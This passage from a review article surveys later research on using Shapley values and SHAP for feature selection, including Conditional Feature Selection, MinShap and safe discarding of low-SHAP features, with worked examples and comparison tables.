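Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on real data by retraining models on thousands of feature subsets and checking whether a subset's total SAGE value predicted how well its model performed. The correlation was 0.99 for a bank's marketing data but only 0.49 for images of handwritten digits, where the features are 784 pixels and many neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Even so, models retrained on SAGE's top-ranked pixels performed better than models retrained on those chosen by the other methods they tried, which did not include mean absolute SHAP.

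## How has later research used and answered the paper?

Papers that cite *Shapley values for feature selection* disagree about how far the Shapley value itself is responsible for SHAP's limitations. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) list the paper among studies of these limitations, and add that most of the limitations can be attributed to existing tools and not necessarily to the theory. That explanation doesn't fit the paper's taxicab and secret-holder games, which involve no software or approximation.

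Létoffé and colleagues are more worried about cases where exact SHAP values mislead. In their example, a regression tree has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the tree predicts 1 whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, it predicts −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. When both features are 1, learning feature 1 first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, but learning it after feature 2 lowers the expected prediction from 1.25 to 1. These changes average to 0, so feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 0. Feature 2 gets 0.25, although changing it alone would not change the prediction.

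They blame the evaluation function and propose replacements for it, but keep the Shapley formula. The removal rule cannot be the cause here, since the features are independent. The example supports Fryer and colleagues' claim that the relevance of Shapley values depends on how the game is formulated. But a new evaluation function would not fix the ranking rule in the secret-holder game, where the scores already measure what the analyst cares about.

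### The cost of averaging on real data

In *Conditional Feature Selection*, Huber and Steinhage (2024) try to measure how much accuracy is lost by averaging. They first set conditions for a good evaluation function, drawing on four critical works, including the paper by Fryer and colleagues. One condition excludes the marginal rule because it requires the model to predict for unrealistic combinations of values, even though this rule probably explains SAGE's two successes in the earlier simulations. Huber and Steinhage use the tree-based rule from TreeSHAP instead.

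They argue that even with a suitable evaluation function, a feature's Shapley value depends on features the analyst will not select. Their alternative, Conditional Feature Selection (CFS), avoids this by estimating what a trained model would predict from each possible subset of features alone. It then picks the subset whose predictions are closest to those of the full model.

They compared CFS with ranking by absolute Shapley value and with Gini importance, a score built into tree models. For each subset size, they trained a new XGBoost model on the selected features and measured its error on test data. The averages over all sizes were as follows:

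| Prediction target | Shapley ranking | CFS | Gini importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes rented per hour | 71.38 | 66.79 | 81.68 |
| Carbon monoxide (mg/m³) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Soybean yield (bushels per acre) | 4.76 | 4.76 | 5.29 |
| Boston house prices (thousands of dollars) | 5.63 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

CFS lowered the error by about 6% on the bike data, 4% on air quality and 1% on house prices. Huber and Steinhage write that CFS did better on all the datasets, but on soybeans CFS chose the same features as the Shapley ranking. They report no error margins for these averages, so the smaller differences may be noise.

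The bike data show how the ranking goes wrong. For a model with two features, the Shapley ranking picked the hour and the year, while CFS picked the hour and the temperature. Temperature is a better predictor than the year, but the dataset also contains perceived temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with it. The two temperature features share credit, so each ranks below the year. The three-feature model is similar to the secret-holder game. CFS added whether the day was a working day, which cut the error from 106 to 83 bikes. That feature had a low Shapley value because it was the worst predictor on its own and can be derived from the weekday and holiday features.

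The soybean result fits the same explanation. Huber and Steinhage grouped 1,129 features into 13 blocks, mostly by satellite sensor. Each method had to select or reject each block as a whole, so credit was no longer divided among similar features.

These results support the objection to averaging, though the loss in performance was modest. The loss could be larger than the table shows, because CFS searches for the subset that best imitates the full model, which is not always the subset that best predicts the true outcomes.

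They also weaken another argument in the preprint. Fryer and colleagues point out that an exact calculation of Shapley values evaluates every submodel, so an analyst could just pick the best one. TreeSHAP doesn't need to evaluate them all. It took 3 seconds or less on each dataset, while CFS took between 7 and 21 minutes, and CFS's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. For a tree model with hundreds of features, an analyst can still compute the Shapley ranking even though an exhaustive search is infeasible.

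### Replacing the average with the minimum

Zheng and Raskutti cite the paper, along with Ma and Tourani's, for the Markov boundary examples. They take these as evidence that ranking features by Shapley value cannot generally recover the best subset. Their method, MinShap, uses the smallest of a feature's marginal contributions instead of the average, so it keeps only features that improve every submodel they join.

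The method relies on a condition called null monotonicity. If a feature adds nothing to some subset S, it must also add nothing to any larger subset that contains S. Under this condition, Zheng and Raskutti prove that a feature's smallest contribution is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to a model that has all the others. If the smallest contribution is zero, the feature adds nothing to some subset, so by the condition it adds nothing to the full set of other features. Conversely, if it adds nothing to the full set, one of its contributions is zero. That contribution is the smallest as long as the evaluation function never falls when features are added, because then no contribution can be negative.

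Zheng and Raskutti do not apply MinShap to the games or simulations of Fryer and colleagues, but the results follow from the scores of the submodels. These are calculations for exact scores, without sampling noise:

| Case | Smallest contributions | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Taxicab game | 0, 0 and 3 | Feature 3 |
| First Markov boundary experiment | Z: 0; each X feature: 1/48 | The three X features |
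| Secret-holder game | 0, 0 and 0 | None |

MinShap solves the taxicab game and drops the redundant feature Z in the Markov boundary experiment. In the secret-holder game, it keeps no features, because each feature adds nothing to at least one subset.

Removing feature 3, the copy of feature 2, beforehand solves only part of the problem. The smallest contributions of features 1 and 2 are then 0 and 7, so MinShap keeps only feature 2, which scores 7, while both features together score 10. Feature 1 violates null monotonicity because it adds 0 on its own but 3 when combined with feature 2.

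The preprint's simulated version of the game has no copies, but feature 1 still scores 0.00 on its own. The smallest contributions of the other two features are 0.13 and 0.11, so MinShap would keep features 2 and 3, the same wrong pair that the Shapley ranking picks. Together they score 0.27, compared with 1.52 for all three features.

### When does null monotonicity hold?

Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition from two assumptions about causes. The first is that the target does not cause any of the features. With two thermometers that share a fault, this assumption fails if the target is the temperature, since the temperature causes the readings. The second assumption, called faithfulness, rules out two effects cancelling exactly and hiding a dependence.

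However, their lemma is too strong as stated. Suppose a shop wants to predict ice cream sales, which depend on the temperature. It has an accurate temperature measurement, a faulty thermometer's reading and a record of the fault. Sales don't affect any of these features. The record is useless alone but becomes useful alongside the faulty reading, so null monotonicity fails. MinShap still makes the right selection, because the accurate measurement makes the other two features redundant. If every relevant cause is among the features, those features that directly affect the target improve every submodel (given faithfulness and a suitable loss), and the rest are redundant once these are included.

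If the shop has no accurate measurement, it needs both the faulty reading and the record. MinShap would drop the record because it adds nothing on its own. The method is therefore safest when the analyst has measured all the important causes, which is hard to verify.

### How well does MinShap work in tests?

If the theorem applies, MinShap should select the same features as the leave-one-out score LOCO (Leave Out COvariates). Any advantage over LOCO must come from how the two methods perform on limited data. A redundant feature is less likely to appear useful by chance in many comparisons than in one.

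Zheng and Raskutti tested this on four kinds of simulated data with 20 features and 3,000 samples, repeating each test 100 times. MinShap used 50 random orders of the features. It selected features more accurately than LOCO and the generalised covariance measure (GCM). LOCO tended to keep irrelevant features, while GCM tended to miss relevant ones. GCM predicts both a feature and the target from the other features, then checks whether the two sets of errors vary together.

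They also measured stability as the average overlap between the features selected in different runs, where 1 means identical selections:

| Simulated data | MinShap | LOCO | LOCO with stability selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects and interactions | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Non-linear, non-additive | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

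Stability selection runs a method on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that the method chooses at least 80% of the time. With stability selection, LOCO was about as stable as MinShap, and about as accurate on three of the four kinds of data, but it took much longer to run. MinShap's advantage over this version of LOCO is therefore mostly speed.

Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with LOCO, GCM and the lasso (a linear method), but not with the Shapley ranking, so they did not directly test whether the minimum selects features better than the average. Their data also seem to favor MinShap in one respect. In the linear and conditional-interaction models, the features that matter only as part of a product are correlated with their partners, so each carries some signal on its own, unlike the secret holder.

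MinShap does worse than LOCO and GCM in small samples, where it misses relevant features. The first Markov boundary experiment suggests why. LOCO has to detect the drop of 1/8 in explained variance when one X feature is removed from the full model. MinShap has to detect a gain six times smaller, the 1/48 that an X feature adds to a model containing only Z. Using more random orders makes MinShap more likely to include the hardest comparison. With 1,000 samples, using more orders reduced the number of irrelevant features kept but increased the number of relevant ones missed. For such cases, Zheng and Raskutti suggest less strict versions that require a feature to help in most orders instead of all of them.

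On real data, MinShap gave smaller and more stable selections, sometimes with higher prediction error. For California house prices with XGBoost, it selected four features and had a mean squared error of 0.328, compared with 0.326 for LOCO with seven features. With a random forest, it selected only income, latitude and longitude, and the error was 0.346, about 8% higher than LOCO's 0.320.

Other researchers also prefer scores based on what a feature adds to the full model. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values take much more computation than LOCO and offer little beyond it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proposes a "minimal axiom", under which a feature has zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the target once all the other features are known. Shapley values violate this axiom. Fryer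 and colleagues had mentioned a related axiom from game theory, which gives zero to players who are not essential.

Duplicate features are a problem for the minimal axiom too, because each is redundant given the other, so both get zero. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, who propose the axiom, assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated features first if necessary.

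### Related work on the axioms

Two further works reach related conclusions without citing the paper. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that the axioms govern only how a method combines the scores of the subsets, not where those scores come from, so a fair way of combining scores cannot correct a badly chosen evaluation function. They therefore see the axioms as weak support for using Shapley values in explanation, much as Fryer and colleagues do for feature selection.

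Fryer and colleagues think efficiency works against feature selection, while Il Idrissi and colleagues consider it the one property that matters for explanation, because it makes the values add up to a quantity the analyst has chosen to study. Il Idrissi and colleagues also describe proportional marginal effects, a method that satisfies efficiency but can still give redundant features zero. In their example, the model adds two independent features and ignores a third, which has a correlation of ρ with the first. The third feature's Shapley value is ρ²/4 of the variance, or 9% when ρ is 0.6, but its proportional marginal effect is zero.

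### Can an analyst safely drop features with low SHAP values?

The ranking rule also assumes that features at the bottom of the list are unimportant. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can be false under the marginal rule, where a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every case in the data even though the model's predictions depend on it.

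They constructed their examples with a linear program, but a small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two features, each with values 0, 1 and 2, and produces the outputs below. The five combinations without brackets are equally common in the data, and those in brackets never occur.

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 | Feature 2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | 6 | (−4) | (−24) |
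| Feature 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | (10) |
| Feature 1 = 2 | (−3) | 2 | 2 |

In the data, feature 1 completely determines the output, which is 6, 0 or 2 and averages 2. If both features are 0 and feature 1 joins first, the marginal rule fills in feature 2 with values from the whole dataset, which brings in the outputs −4 and −24. The expected output falls by 6, from 2 to −4. If feature 1 joins second in the same case, the expected output rises by 6, from 0 to 6. These changes cancel, as they do in all five cases, so feature 1 always gets zero credit and feature 2 gets all of it.

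A trained model is unlikely to produce exactly this pattern. But the SHAP values depend on the outputs in brackets, which nothing in the training data controls.

As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before calculating SHAP values, so that the unrealistic combinations appear as cases too. In the example above, feature 1 then gets a SHAP value of −14 when it is 0 and feature 2 is 2. They prove that a feature has zero SHAP values across all such combinations if and only if the model does not depend on it there.

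They also prove a version for small SHAP values. Suppose a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and one feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that ignores that feature approximates the model on that distribution with a mean squared error of less than d²ε. A similar result, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP values.

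This bound is loose. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so with 20 features the theorem improves on this only if ε is below 0.25/400, or about 0.0006. The bound also describes average performance on the shuffled data, which may differ from performance on real cases.

The guarantee concerns whether a particular model uses a feature, whereas Fryer and colleagues ask whether other features in the data contain the same information. If a model gives equal weight to two identical blood tests, it depends on both, and shuffling will correctly show this, but a hospital could retrain the model with only one of the tests and lose no information. Shuffling can therefore keep an analyst from discarding a feature that the current model needs, but it does not identify features that a new model could do without. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist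 for eliminating features, and that they wanted to make a common practice sounder.

### SHAP-based selection in practice

Researchers commonly use SHAP values to judge the overall importance of features, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite ten scientific papers from 2022 to 2024 as examples. Researchers also continue to develop feature selection methods based on SHAP. *IterSHAP* (2024) introduces an iterative method for small datasets with many features, and reports that the method found informative features and improved classification in simulations and an application.

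Huber and Steinhage describe other successful uses, including a framework by Zacharias and colleagues that used fewer features on a variety of datasets with almost no change in accuracy. In Huber and Steinhage's own experiments, the Shapley ranking had a lower average error than Gini importance on all four datasets. The error was 13% lower for bike rentals and 10% lower for soybeans, but less than 1% lower for Boston house prices. They conclude that the Shapley ranking is a reasonable choice for applied problems where an exhaustive search would take too long.
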